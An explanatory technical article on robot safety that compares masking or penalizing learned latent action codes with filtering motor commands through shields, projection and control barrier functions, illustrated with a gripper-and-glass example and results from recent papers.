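# Forbidding unsafe actions in a learned latent action space versus in the real control space

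## What are latent action codes, and where can an action be forbidden?

A latent action code (a code, for short) is a discrete symbol or short vector, learned by a neural network, that stands for an action. Some recent robot systems choose a code instead of choosing motor commands directly, and a second network, the decoder, turns the code into motor commands. The main reason for this design is that a network can learn codes from video alone. Video of hands and robots moving objects is plentiful, but recordings that pair each image with the exact command behind it are scarce and expensive.

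A designer can rule out dangerous behavior in such a system either at the codes, before the decoder runs, or at the commands, after it has run. These options are not equivalent, because one code may lead to different commands, and one command to different results, depending on where the robot is and what is next to it. So it matters at which layer the designer can state a safety constraint accurately.

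### States, commands and effects

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, the state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as the joint angles, the position of a glass, and whether the gripper is holding anything. A real robot never has access to the full state, only to camera images and joint readings. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that picks an action in a given state, usually by assigning a probability to each option. A motor command is what the robot executes, such as a joint velocity, a torque or a displacement of the hand. The effect is what the command changes in the world.

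The same command can have different effects in different situations. Moving the hand 3 cm forward is harmless over an empty table but knocks over a glass if one stands 2 cm in front of it. Most safety rules people care about concern effects, such as not breaking the glass. A rule about commands or codes is a translation of such a rule into terms a controller can enforce.

### How a network learns codes from video

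Take a video frame o and a somewhat later frame o′. An inverse model receives both and outputs a code z for whatever turned the one into the other. A forward model receives the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame:

z = I(o, o′)

predicted o′ = F(o, z)

Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the difference between the predicted frame and the real one, without any labels for what the person or robot in the video did. The code has to carry whatever information the forward model needs, beyond the earlier frame, to predict the later one correctly. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning from video, describes this pair of networks as a common design and calls the pair a latent action model.

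Without further constraints, the inverse model could copy all of o′ into z, and the forward model could copy it out again. The prediction would be perfect, but the code would be useless as an action. Designers therefore put a bottleneck on z. A common method is vector quantization, which replaces the inverse model's output with the nearest entry in a small learned table, the codebook, and uses the index of that entry as the code. Other systems keep z continuous but give it very few dimensions or penalize the information it carries.

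*Learning to Act Anywhere with Task-centric Latent Actions* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniVLA, a vision-language-action model, meaning a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to commands. Its inverse model compares frames about one second apart. Its forward model predicts the later frame's features, as computed by a pretrained vision network, rather than its raw pixels, so texture and lighting matter less. UniVLA encodes each transition as four symbols from a codebook of 16, which allows 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations. OpenVLA, an earlier model that predicts commands directly, has 256⁷, or roughly 7 × 10¹⁶. Bu and colleagues credit the smaller space with much faster training (960 GPU-hours of pretraining against 21,500). The small codebook also makes forbidding codes look attractive, because a person could review all 16 symbols by hand.

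A latent action code can capture more than the action, because frames also change when the camera shakes or somebody walks past. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) notes that latent action models in practice capture all the visual change in a scene, though the problem is small in its own robot recordings, where almost nothing moves except the robot. UniVLA addresses this by training in two stages. In the first, both models also receive the written instruction, so the codes capture what the instruction does not explain, such as camera shifts and newly appearing objects. The second stage freezes that codebook, removes the instruction and adds a second codebook, which has to capture the task-related motion. The policy uses only codes from the second codebook. Zheng and colleagues regard the separation as approximate, and it probably cannot be exact, because a quirk of viewpoint that helps prediction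 can still end up in a code.

Codes can also omit movements that change few pixels, such as a gripper closing or a wrist rotating. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *villa-X* that a model that learns from pixels tends to neglect these movements. They added another forward model that must predict the robot's joint readings and commands from the code. On simulated tasks, this raised average success from 32.3 to 40.8 percent for one robot arm, but only from 57.4 to 58.5 percent for another. The omission may matter more for safety than these success rates suggest, because a designer might want to forbid actions such as closing the gripper.

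Accurate prediction does not show that the codes are good either, because the forward model can often guess most of the next frame from the current one and barely use the code. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (Fu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared several latent action models and found that the one with the lowest reconstruction error had neither the most consistent codes nor the highest success when a planner used it.

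### From codes to commands

At run time there is no later frame to look at. The robot needs a policy that picks a code from the current observation, and it needs the decoder. UniVLA's developers get training data for the policy by running the finished inverse model over their videos, which labels each frame with a code, and they then train a large vision-language model to predict those labels from the image and the instruction. The decoder is the only part that needs recorded commands from the particular robot, and it is small, at 10.8 million parameters. It condenses the camera image into a single query vector and uses that vector to extract from the codes what the present scene calls for. In symbols, with s for the state (or as much of it as the camera shows) and u for the command,

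u = D(s, z),

and the same z may give different commands in front of different scenes.

Not every decoder works this way. *ELA* (Hsu and Stone, 2026) uses a decoder with 4 million parameters that takes only the code and returns an action chunk, a short sequence of commands produced in one step. The decoder is trained jointly with the inverse model and the policy so that the codes are easy to predict and decode. Hsu and Stone tested ELA on ten long tabletop tasks in simulation, with 50 demonstrations per task, only five of which had recorded commands. An ordinary imitation policy, which could learn only from those five, succeeded 31 percent of the time, while the same kind of policy with ELA's codes, which could learn from all 50, succeeded 54 percent of the time. *NAT* (Jawaid, Swerdlow and Xiang, 2026) uses no video. It learns codes by compressing 49,000 hours of recorded movements, turning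 32 time steps into 14 symbols. Its decoder has no access to the scene, so a given sequence of symbols always yields the same commands on a given robot.

For anyone who wants to forbid things, the difference is considerable. Where the decoder ignores the state, a ban on a code is a ban on commands that the designer can list in advance. Where it uses the state, a ban on a code is a ban on whatever the decoder would have produced at that moment. (Even a fixed command can have varying effects, as with the glass.)

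Some systems no longer use codes by the time the robot moves. LAPA, an influential early method, uses code prediction only as pretraining. Zheng and colleagues explain that its developers then replace the part of the network that outputs codes with one that outputs commands. In *ViPRA*, by Routray, Pan and colleagues (2025), the network learns from video with a codebook of eight entries, but the finished controller computes commands from the two latest camera frames and the instruction. Neither system has a code to forbid at run time. villa-X is an intermediate case. Its command network receives codes along with the image, the instruction and the joint readings, but Chen and colleagues remove all access to the codes in half of the training cases to keep the network from relying on them too much. A network trained this way can presumably produce much the same motion without the code, so forbidding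 the code might have little effect.

### Where a restriction can act

In a system that keeps its codes, the chain is this:

state → (policy) → code → (decoder) → command → (world) → effect

The policy assigns probabilities to codes, and the decoder converts these into probabilities of commands. *LASER* (2026) formalizes this for decoders that are deterministic given the state and the code. With finitely many codes, the probability of command u in state s is the sum of the probabilities of all codes z for which D(s, z) = u. Banning a code therefore removes a command only if no other code decodes to the same command in that state.

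A mask acts between the policy and the decoder. It sets the probability of certain codes to zero and rescales the rest. A fixed mask bans the same codes in every state, while a state-dependent mask is recomputed for each state. To say which codes a mask ought to ban, start from the safe command set U(s), the commands that the designer permits in state s. The safe code set is then

Z(s) = { z : D(s, z) is in U(s) },

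the codes that the decoder turns into permitted commands. The state enters twice here, once because it settles which commands are permissible and once because it settles what the decoder does with a code.

A safety filter, also called a shield, acts between the decoder and the motors. It checks the proposed command and changes unsafe ones, for instance by projection, which substitutes the nearest safe command. When one code yields a chunk of commands, a filter can alter some and leave others unchanged, whereas a mask must allow or forbid the whole chunk.

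A penalty discourages unsafe actions during training. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual formulation. Each step has a reward and a cost c(s, u), which is positive when the command violates a constraint. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a threshold κ. A designer can also assign the cost to the code instead of the command. Either way, the penalized action remains available, and because the threshold applies to an expectation, a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally do something very bad.

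The effect comes at the end of the chain. A module can prevent an effect only by predicting it and acting on the command or code that would cause it.

### Latent actions and latent states

Predicting effects often involves a latent state, which is easily confused with a latent action. A latent state is a learned summary of the robot's situation. In the distinction that Zheng and colleagues draw, a latent action summarizes what changed between two observations, and a policy can select it. Researchers use "latent safety" for work on both.

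Latent safety filters evaluate actions in a learned space of states, but the actions they block are ordinary motor commands. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) proposed them for failures that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. An encoder turns the camera image into a latent state. A learned world model predicts the next latent state if the robot executes the proposed command, and a value function estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure from there. If so, the robot executes the command; otherwise, the filter substitutes a fallback command.

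Koirala and colleagues also speak of latent safety constraints, but their latent variable is an action code as defined here. A decoder turns it, together with the state, into a command, and the constraint confines the policy to a region of the code space. The word "code" can also mislead. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026), the "latent code" is a seven-number compression of a robot arm's joint angles and hand position, which makes it a latent state. Some systems contain both latent states and latent actions. LingBot-VA 2.0, a robot model that Zhang, Li and colleagues describe in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), learns a latent state for each stretch of video and a latent action for each step from one state to the next. When the terminology is unclear, it helps to ask whether the vector describes the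 current situation or what to do next.

### A gripper and a glass

A toy case has all the parts of the chain and is small enough to work out by hand. A gripper moves along a line toward a glass that stands at 10 cm. The state is the gripper's position, x cm. A command u is a displacement between −4 and 4 cm, with positive values toward the glass, and its effect is to put the gripper at x + u. A command is safe if x + u is at most 9, which keeps the gripper at least 1 cm short of the glass. The safe command set is therefore

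U(x) = { u between −4 and 4 : x + u ≤ 9 }.

The policy does not choose u. It chooses one of four codes, each of which stands for a single command, and the decoder does the rest:

| Code | Command when the gripper is at x |
|---|---|
| A | half the remaining distance to the glass, up to 4 cm: the smaller of (10 − x)/2 and 4 |
| B | +3 |
| C | −2 |
| D | +2 if x is below 5, otherwise −2 |

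## How are unsafe motor commands blocked before they are executed?

Suppose the gripper is at 7 cm and the policy picks code B. The decoder turns this into the command +3, which would move the gripper to 10 cm and into the glass. A safety filter needs only the state and the command to catch this, so methods developed for robots without codes work unchanged.

### When a command counts as safe

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey with a benchmark, describes the check as a safety function φ(s, u), which equals 1 if a verification procedure has shown command u to be safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function must never return 1 for a dangerous command, but it may return 0 for a safe one that the procedure fails to verify. The verified commands are therefore a subset of the safe command set U(s), and often a proper subset.

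To verify u, the procedure computes every state the robot might reach by executing it, allowing for uncertainty about how the robot and its surroundings behave. All of these states must be safe, and the robot must have at least one command available from each that passes the same check. This second requirement, a safe continuation, has no effect in the toy case as it stands, because the gripper can always stop, but it matters once the gripper has momentum. Suppose each displacement can be at most 1 cm smaller than the one before, and the gripper has just moved 3 cm to arrive at 5 cm. The command +3 would take it to 8 cm, which is within the limit of 9, but the command is still unsafe because the next displacement would have to be at least +2, and the gripper would reach the glass. The command +2 is safe because the gripper can move to 7 cm, then 8, and stop there.

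Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) make the same point in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* with a chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to disaster. The mistake is the action that enters the chain, although the damage occurs only at the end.

A robot that starts in a state with a verified command can stay safe for the whole period the verification covers. This follows by induction, because executing a verified command leads only to safe states that also have a verified command. Engineers often compute a control invariant set in advance, which is a set of states from which some command always keeps the robot inside the set. At run time, the filter then only has to check that the next state is in this set. Alternatively, the filter predicts the robot's motion several steps ahead and checks that it can end in a region already known to be safe.

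### Shields and replacement

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "after a warning, stay still until the operator confirms". The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states. Before learning starts, an algorithm combines the rule and the model into an automaton that determines which actions could lead to a violation in each state. At run time, the agent proposes a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, or a randomly chosen safe one if the whole list is unsafe.

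The construction depends only on the rule, the abstraction and the agent's output actions, which makes it attractive for neural networks nobody can inspect, including a learned decoder. However, somebody must supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. The computation needed to build the automaton also grows exponentially with the number of states, according to Krasowski and colleagues. This limits the original method to small, discrete problems, which excludes controlling a robot arm with continuous joint angles.

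*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) calls this arrangement post-shielding, because the shield acts after the agent has chosen. In pre-shielding, the shield restricts the agent's options beforehand, which amounts to a state-dependent mask on commands.

Replacement is the general form of post-shielding. If φ(s, u) = 1, the robot executes u. Otherwise it executes a substitute that depends only on the state. The substitute can be a random draw from the verified commands or the output of a failsafe controller, such as one that brakes. For the gripper at 7 cm, where the safe commands run from −4 to +2, a random draw might turn +3 into −1.6, while a braking controller would turn it into 0. A failsafe controller requires little computation because the filter needs only one safe command. With either method, though, the substitute may be unrelated to the purpose of the policy's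 original command.

A designer without a model could build the shield from experience. Shperberg and colleagues keep a table of every state-action pair that proved catastrophic and forbid those pairs to every agent sharing the table. In a discrete world, this ensures that no agent repeats a recorded mistake. But a robot with continuous joint angles practically never returns to exactly the same state, so the table would almost never apply. A classifier trained on the table could generalize to similar states, but it might allow a recorded mistake to happen again.

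### Projection and control barrier functions

In terms of the safety function, projection replaces a proposed command u with

the command û that minimizes the distance between û and u, subject to φ(s, û) = 1.

At 7 cm, the nearest safe command to +3 is +2, and the gripper ends up at exactly 9 cm. Projection typically moves an unsafe command to the edge of the permitted set, where even small errors can be unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues also observed in experiments that a few projections in a row could leave the agent with very few safe commands.

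A control barrier function avoids some of this by slowing the approach. It is a function h of the state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, together with a rule on how fast h may shrink. For the gripper, take h(x) = 9 − x, the distance to the limit, and require that h lose at most half its value in a single step. Since command u moves the gripper to x + u, the rule becomes

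h(x + u) ≥ h(x)/2

9 − x − u ≥ (9 − x)/2

u ≤ (9 − x)/2.

At x = 7 the limit is 1, so the filter cuts +3 to +1 and the gripper moves to 8 cm. If the policy keeps choosing code B, the filter cuts the next commands to +0.5 and +0.25. The remaining distance shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and never reaches zero. In general, h after t steps is at least its starting value divided by 2ᵗ, so a gripper that starts inside the position limit stays inside it.

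More generally, the next value of h must be at least (1 − γ) times the current one, where 0 < γ ≤ 1. The gripper example uses γ = 0.5. With γ = 1, the rule reduces to the plain limit x + u ≤ 9, which would have allowed +2. A smaller γ permits fewer commands but makes the gripper approach the limit more gently. At 5 cm, for example, +3 is in the safe command set of the original gripper without momentum, but the barrier rule with γ = 0.5 reduces it to +2.

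Because this calculation doesn't use the codes, the filter would need no change if someone retrained the decoder so that B stood for +4 or its meaning depended on the position. This is the strongest practical argument for constraining the commands.

For a robot arm, h is typically the gap between the gripper and an obstacle. When the command affects the robot's motion linearly, or to a good approximation does, the barrier rule is a linear inequality in the command. Each obstacle adds one inequality. Finding the nearest command that satisfies them all is a quadratic program, an optimization problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

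Finding a suitable h is harder. The function 9 − x does not work for the gripper with momentum. If that gripper has just moved 4 cm and arrived at 7 cm, its next displacement must be at least +3 cm, but the barrier rule allows at most +1 cm. No command satisfies both, so a valid h would have to account for speed several centimeters earlier. A filter that uses model predictive control instead searches at every step for a sequence of commands that starts close to the proposed command and ends in a known safe region. If the search fails, the robot continues with the sequence found at the previous step, which still leads to safety.

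### What the guarantee assumes

Krasowski and colleagues call a method "provably safe" only if it rules out safety violations both during and after training. The proof depends on assumptions that a real robot may not meet.

The filter needs a model of the dynamics whose predicted set of outcomes always contains the true one, but the model can otherwise be much simpler than reality. If the motors can overshoot by 2 mm, the model has to include a 2 mm overshoot. It also has to cover the possible movements of other things, such as people and vehicles. If these could cause a collision that the robot cannot prevent, designers often weaken the specification so that the collision does not count as the robot's violation.

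The filter also needs the state, measured to within a known error. If the gripper's position sensor can be off by 0.5 cm, the filter has to treat a reading of 7 as if it might be 7.5, and should cut +3 to +0.75 instead of +1. If the robot locates objects with a camera, the vision system's errors must also be bounded, which is much harder than bounding those of a joint sensor.

Finally, a safe correction must exist whenever the filter needs one. The induction argument guarantees this if the robot starts in a provably safe state and the other assumptions hold. If they fail, for example because somebody pushes the arm, the robot may reach a state with no verified command, which leaves projection undefined. Even a perfect filter covers only the harms that its model represents, so a barrier function for the gripper does not stop a spoon held in the gripper from hitting the glass.

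### Comparing the corrections on two control tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and state-dependent masks as ways of correcting a command by training agents on two standard tasks. In one, the agent keeps a pendulum upright by applying a torque. In the other, which has six state variables and two commands, a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point despite bounded random disturbances. All three methods used the same precomputed set of safe states, so differences in the results come from how commands are corrected, not how they are checked. The researchers ran each method with five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and continuous and discrete PPO), using ten random seeds per algorithm.

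Safeguarded agents never violated the constraints, while agents without a safeguard violated them during training and even after their learning had converged. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe commands with randomly drawn safe ones earned the highest average reward and required considerably fewer interventions than projection. Both methods improved when a constant penalty was added to the reward each time the safeguard intervened. With the penalty, they earned more on average than agents without a safeguard and triggered the safeguard least often. Small rounding errors could leave projection's optimization without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to people who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

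The theory predicts no violations, so their absence mostly confirms that the implementations were correct. The ranking is more informative, but it comes from agents learning small stabilization tasks from scratch. A random safe command can help such an agent explore, but it would probably just disrupt a finished policy in the middle of a grasp. The filters that researchers built for pretrained robot policies in 2026 output commands much closer to the ones the policies propose.

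### Filters on pretrained robot policies

Vision-language-action models can learn some caution from careful demonstrations, and *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much. Its 75 simulated tasks include grasping objects at a safe spot, working alongside a person, and avoiding clutter or a human hand that is holding something. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and ended an episode as a failure at the first safety violation. The best model overall, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 35 to 89 percent of episodes, depending on task type and difficulty. UniVLA, which chooses among latent action codes, succeeded in 11 to 47 percent and did worse than π0.5 in every category.

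In the hardest version of the human-hand tasks, going from 50 to 500 demonstrations per task reduced the collision rate of π0.5 only from 12.7 to 10.0 percent, while a conventional motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene had no collisions. Rearranging the objects on a cluttered table raised the collision rate of π0.5 from 2.7 to 6.3 percent, even though its success rate hardly changed. Since training on demonstrations alone does not eliminate collisions, there is good reason to check commands at run time as well.

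Such a filter has to distinguish obstacles from the object the robot is meant to handle. If it treated every object as an obstacle, the robot could never pick anything up. The command alone doesn't identify the target, because a displacement toward a cup looks the same whether the task is to grasp the cup or to reach past it. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the target can be identified from a single attention head in the π0.5 policy. The head weights different parts of the camera image and reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to handle. Their filter removes this object from the list of obstacles, encloses every other object in an ellipsoid, and applies a barrier rule to the proposed hand displacement. It treats all objects as obstacles if none clearly stands out, and stops the robot if no correction is feasible. The additional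 computation takes 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available at 20 commands per second.

The attention-guided filter was tested on SafeLIBERO, a separate benchmark that places obstacles near the target or in the robot's path, with an added level on which the obstacle moves. A comparison filter received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator, but only once, at the start of the episode. With static obstacles, the comparison filter did slightly better, with collisions in 21 percent of episodes against 27 percent, averaged over the four groups of tasks. With moving obstacles, it collided in 71 percent, hardly better than no filter, while the attention-guided filter stayed at 27 percent. The two filters used essentially the same barrier rule but differed in how current the measured state was.

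Park and colleagues protect only the hand, so the robot's elbow can still knock things over. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extends the barrier to five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. A vision-language model names the hazard at the start, a detector locates it, and the filter follows it by tracking points in the camera image. With static hazards and the hazard's estimated position held fixed, guarding the additional links reduced collisions from 31.3 to 25.2 percent of episodes. In a small physical test, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

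This filter also shows that "the command" can be defined at different levels. π0.5 outputs a displacement of the hand, and a lower-level controller works out how the joints should move to produce it. Many joint motions produce the same hand displacement, so the filter can only estimate where the forearm will go. A filter on hand displacements therefore has a milder form of the problem that a filter on codes has, because a state-dependent translation still follows it. In Agarwal's tests, however, the geometry given to the filter seems to have mattered more than the level at which it acted. OSCBF, a filter on joint torques, collided in 49 percent of episodes around moving hazards, against 27 percent for the multi-link filter, but it used a robot model that ended short of the open fingertips. When Agarwal enclosed the hazard in a larger shape, OSCBF's collision rate in one of the conditions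 fell to 25.8 percent, not significantly different from the multi-link filter's 22.4 percent.

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) works directly with joint angles and needs no barrier function. It samples about a thousand joint configurations around the current one, tests each for collisions in a simulator that mirrors the real scene, and cuts away the colliding parts until a statistical test shows, with 99.5 percent confidence, that less than 2 percent of the remaining region is in collision. It then shortens the proposed motion without changing its direction in joint space, which is a form of masking for continuous commands. Beaudin and colleagues tested the filter on diffusion policies, which generate motions by gradually refining random noise, and on a human operator who deliberately steered the arm into obstacles.

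Policies like these produce commands in chunks. Agarwal's filter checks each of the ten commands in a chunk just before the robot executes it, using the latest measurements. X-Safe corrects the whole chunk in advance, starting each check from the position that the previous corrected command should reach. The 0.5 percent risk applies to each command separately, so the risk for a chunk of ten can reach 5 percent. If the test fails partway through, X-Safe replaces the rest of the chunk with a motion toward the middle of the region it has found. When Beaudin and colleagues made the robot stop instead, success in simulation dropped from 66 to 44 percent because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

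| Filter | Test | Collisions, without → with filter | Task success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | simulation, static obstacles | 82 → 27% of episodes | 56 → 69% |
| Park and colleagues | simulation, moving obstacles | 76 → 27% of episodes | 69 → 69% |
| Agarwal | simulation, average of six hazard conditions | 66 → 27% of episodes | 63 → 61% |
| Beaudin and colleagues | simulation, cluttered bin | 31 → 0.04% of time steps | 73 → 66% |
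| Beaudin and colleagues | physical arm, one obstacle | 100 → 0% of 25 runs | 52 → 44% |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because the test conditions and measures differed. Agarwal counts a collision as soon as the hazard moves by more than 1 mm, and success in the table includes episodes in which the robot completed the task but hit something on the way. The multi-link filter raised the rate of successful, collision-free episodes from 29 to 50 percent. X-Safe checks the entire arm, and its obstacles were known and stayed still or moved only occasionally. These factors probably explain much of its near-zero collision rates.

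Agarwal's proof assumes continuous control and a stationary hazard whose shape and position are known exactly. The deployed filter, which had a collision rate of 27 percent, does not meet these conditions. It estimates the hazard's shape from camera images, updates the hazard's position every fifth step, and approximates the motion of the links. If no correction satisfies the barrier rule, it lets the policy's original command through. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result. In one condition, using the hazard's exact shape and motion lowered collisions only from 22.4 to 18.4 percent, so perception errors explain some of the remaining collisions but not most. Plausible causes of the rest are the unguarded upper arm, the approximated link motion and the uncorrected commands. Averages can also hide perception failures. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language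 model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object.

### Learning the filter itself

All of these filters rely on geometry or a model that somebody supplied. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, replace most of that with learning. Their method still needs a harm function, here also called h but with the opposite sign: it is positive when the robot violates the constraint, and larger for worse violations. From experience, a network called the safety critic learns to estimate Q(s, u), the worst harm that will ever occur if the robot executes u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The ideal critic satisfies

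Q(s, u) = max { h(s), min over u′ of Q(s′, u′) },

where s′ is the state that follows. A command with Q(s, u) ≤ 0 has a safe continuation by definition, so the critic takes over the role of the safety function.

A second network takes the state and the proposed command and returns a corrected command in a single pass, without solving an optimization problem. Its training loss is the squared size of the correction plus a penalty, weighted by λ, for any positive harm the critic predicts (with a small safety margin). If safe commands exist, a large λ makes the network approximate projection onto the safe set. Projection is undefined when no command is safe, but the same loss still favors the command with the least predicted harm.

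Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. With FAITH, the walking robot stayed out in 99.95 percent of 4,096 trials, compared with 80.4 percent without a filter, and earned 97 percent of the unfiltered reward. A barrier filter based on a simplified model of the robot matched this safety rate in its two most cautious settings, but earned less reward. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start, it stayed out in 85.5 percent of trials with FAITH, 84.5 percent with the best barrier filter and 21.5 percent without a filter. Here, FAITH sometimes gave up the robot's balance and let it fall away from the protected area.

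If the critic were exact and the filter projected perfectly onto the accepted commands, the robot would never leave the set of states from which it can stay safe. The trained networks only approximate both, and Zhang and colleagues state that learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee. The size of these errors depends on training choices. In a simple test, a single moving point earned the highest reward outside the permitted range, and FAITH kept it safe in every run where that was possible. With half the maximum penalty weight, FAITH still did so in 99.99 percent of those runs. With a quarter, it did so in almost none, because the policy had learned to collect the reward outside the range and the filter no longer corrected it strongly enough.

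## What does it take to mask or penalize a code instead?

When the gripper is at 7 cm, a safety filter acts only after the decoder has turned code B into the command +3. A mask removes B from the available codes before the policy chooses, so the policy has to pick a different code.

### How a mask changes the choice

The policy network gives each code a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let π(z | s) be the probability of code z in state s, and let m(s, z) be 1 if the mask permits z in that state and 0 if it bans it. The masked policy is

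π′(z | s) = m(s, z) π(z | s) / Σ m(s, z′) π(z′ | s),

where the sum runs over all codes z′. Banned codes get probability zero, and the rest keep their proportions to one another. If the policy rates all four codes equally at 7 cm and the mask bans B, then A, C and D each rise from 25 to 33.3 percent. If the mask bans every code, the denominator is zero and the policy has no choice left.

Masking is simple to program. In *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024) compute a list of ones and zeros from the current state at every step. They then add a very large negative number to the score of each banned action before the softmax. The network that produces the scores needs no modification.

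Masking also changes what the policy learns. Policy-gradient methods raise the score of a choice that led to high reward and lower the other scores. Suppose all four codes start with equal scores, the policy picks A and the reward is 1. Before scaling by a small learning rate, the update without a mask raises A's score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each. With B masked, A's score rises by 0.67, C's and D's fall by 0.33 each, and B's stays the same. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the same arithmetic for a generic action set and prove that the result is a correct gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

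The update has to use the masked probabilities too. Huang and Ontañón also tried drawing actions from the masked policy while computing updates from the unmasked one. The policy then changed much more from one update to the next, and on the largest map of their test game the agent needed 49 percent of the training budget to solve the task, compared with 18 percent when the updates used the masked policy.

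Q-learning works with estimates of value. Here Q(s, z) is the total future reward to expect after choosing z in s (not the harm that FAITH's critic estimates), and each step moves it toward

r + γ · max over z′ in Z(s′) of Q(s′, z′),

where r is the reward just received, γ a discount factor, s′ the next state and Z(s′) the safe code set there. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all codes. A designer could train that way and apply the mask only when the robot chooses, but Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, show with a small example what goes wrong. An agent first picks one of two branches. One branch offers a reward of 3 behind an unsafe state and a safe reward of 1, while the other offers a safe reward of 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the first branch at 3, so the agent enters it, finds the way to the 3 blocked and settles for 1. With the mask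 inside the update, the first branch is worth only 1 and the agent goes for the 2.

### Why a penalty is weaker

A penalty lowers the value of an unsafe code but leaves the code available. Suppose the policy always picks the code with the highest value, and all values lie between 0 and 10 before the penalty. Any penalty above 10 then places every unsafe code below every safe one. If the values have no upper limit, no fixed penalty is enough, since some reward could outweigh it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves both points for a single decision. A policy that samples codes from a softmax can still pick a penalized code, because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

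*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives another argument against penalties. Whether an action is permissible in a given state is fixed, so an agent can rule the action out there after one violation. Rewards are noisy, so the agent has to average them over many attempts. A penalty merges the two into one number, which makes the agent treat permissibility as if it were noisy too.

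Experiments confirm the weakness of penalties. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, where a score of 40 counted as solving the task. Masked agents reached 40 on all four map sizes. Penalized agents reached it only on the smallest map, where a penalty of −0.01 worked but one of −1 left the score at zero. On the larger maps, where a random action is far more likely to be invalid, none of the penalties tested raised the average score above 1. An invalid action in this game only wastes a turn, so these results show how the two methods affect learning but provide little evidence about safety.

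*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) counted actual violations in a simulated town where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and has to avoid running into pedestrians. On the smaller of two maps, they tried six penalties between 0.1 and 1 per violation, and the agents still committed between 94 and 112 violations on average over training. On the larger map, none of the penalized agents learned to reach the goal.

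A penalty can also make the policy give up a code in states where it is safe. If a gripper trains mostly near the glass, B keeps incurring the penalty. The updates that lower B's score there also change parameters the network uses at 2 cm, where B is harmless. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues prove in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) that, for a simplified policy under such conditions, the probability of the action in a state the agent has not yet visited falls exponentially with training. In the survival game Craftax, "descend" is valid only on a staircase. An unmasked agent's probability of choosing it on a staircase dropped from 1 in 43 at the start to less than 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames. Masked agents kept it at 50 percent or more.

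Masking has to continue after training. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, agents on the largest map still scored 17 out of 40. Removing it did much more damage in Craftax, where the score fell from 45.6 to −0.9 because the agents had never learned to tell where an action was valid. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict validity as well, and the agent scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 48.8 with true ones. The predictions were about 99 percent accurate, which is good enough for a game, but a robot arm that chooses several codes per second would quickly run into the remaining errors.

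### Which codes a mask can keep

The safe code set Z(s) contains every code z whose decoded command D(s, z) is in the safe command set U(s). A mask is sound if it never allows a code that decodes to a forbidden command, and exact if it also never bans a code that decodes to a permitted one. Three results follow from the definition of Z(s).

A fixed mask keeps the same set of codes K in every state. If K contains a code z that is not in Z(s) for some state s the robot can be in, the policy can choose z in that state and the robot executes a forbidden command. A fixed mask is therefore sound exactly when K lies inside the intersection of the sets Z(s) over all such states.

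A fixed mask is exact only if K equals Z(s) in every state, which requires Z(s) to be the same set everywhere. Z(s) can vary even when the decoder ignores the state, since B always means +3 but is safe in some positions and unsafe in others. Z(s) can also stay the same when the decoder uses the state. If the gripper had only codes C and D, both would be safe everywhere, even though the meaning of D changes at 5 cm.

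A state-dependent mask can be exact in general. It permits a code when the decoded command passes the command-level test φ:

m(s, z) = φ(s, D(s, z)).

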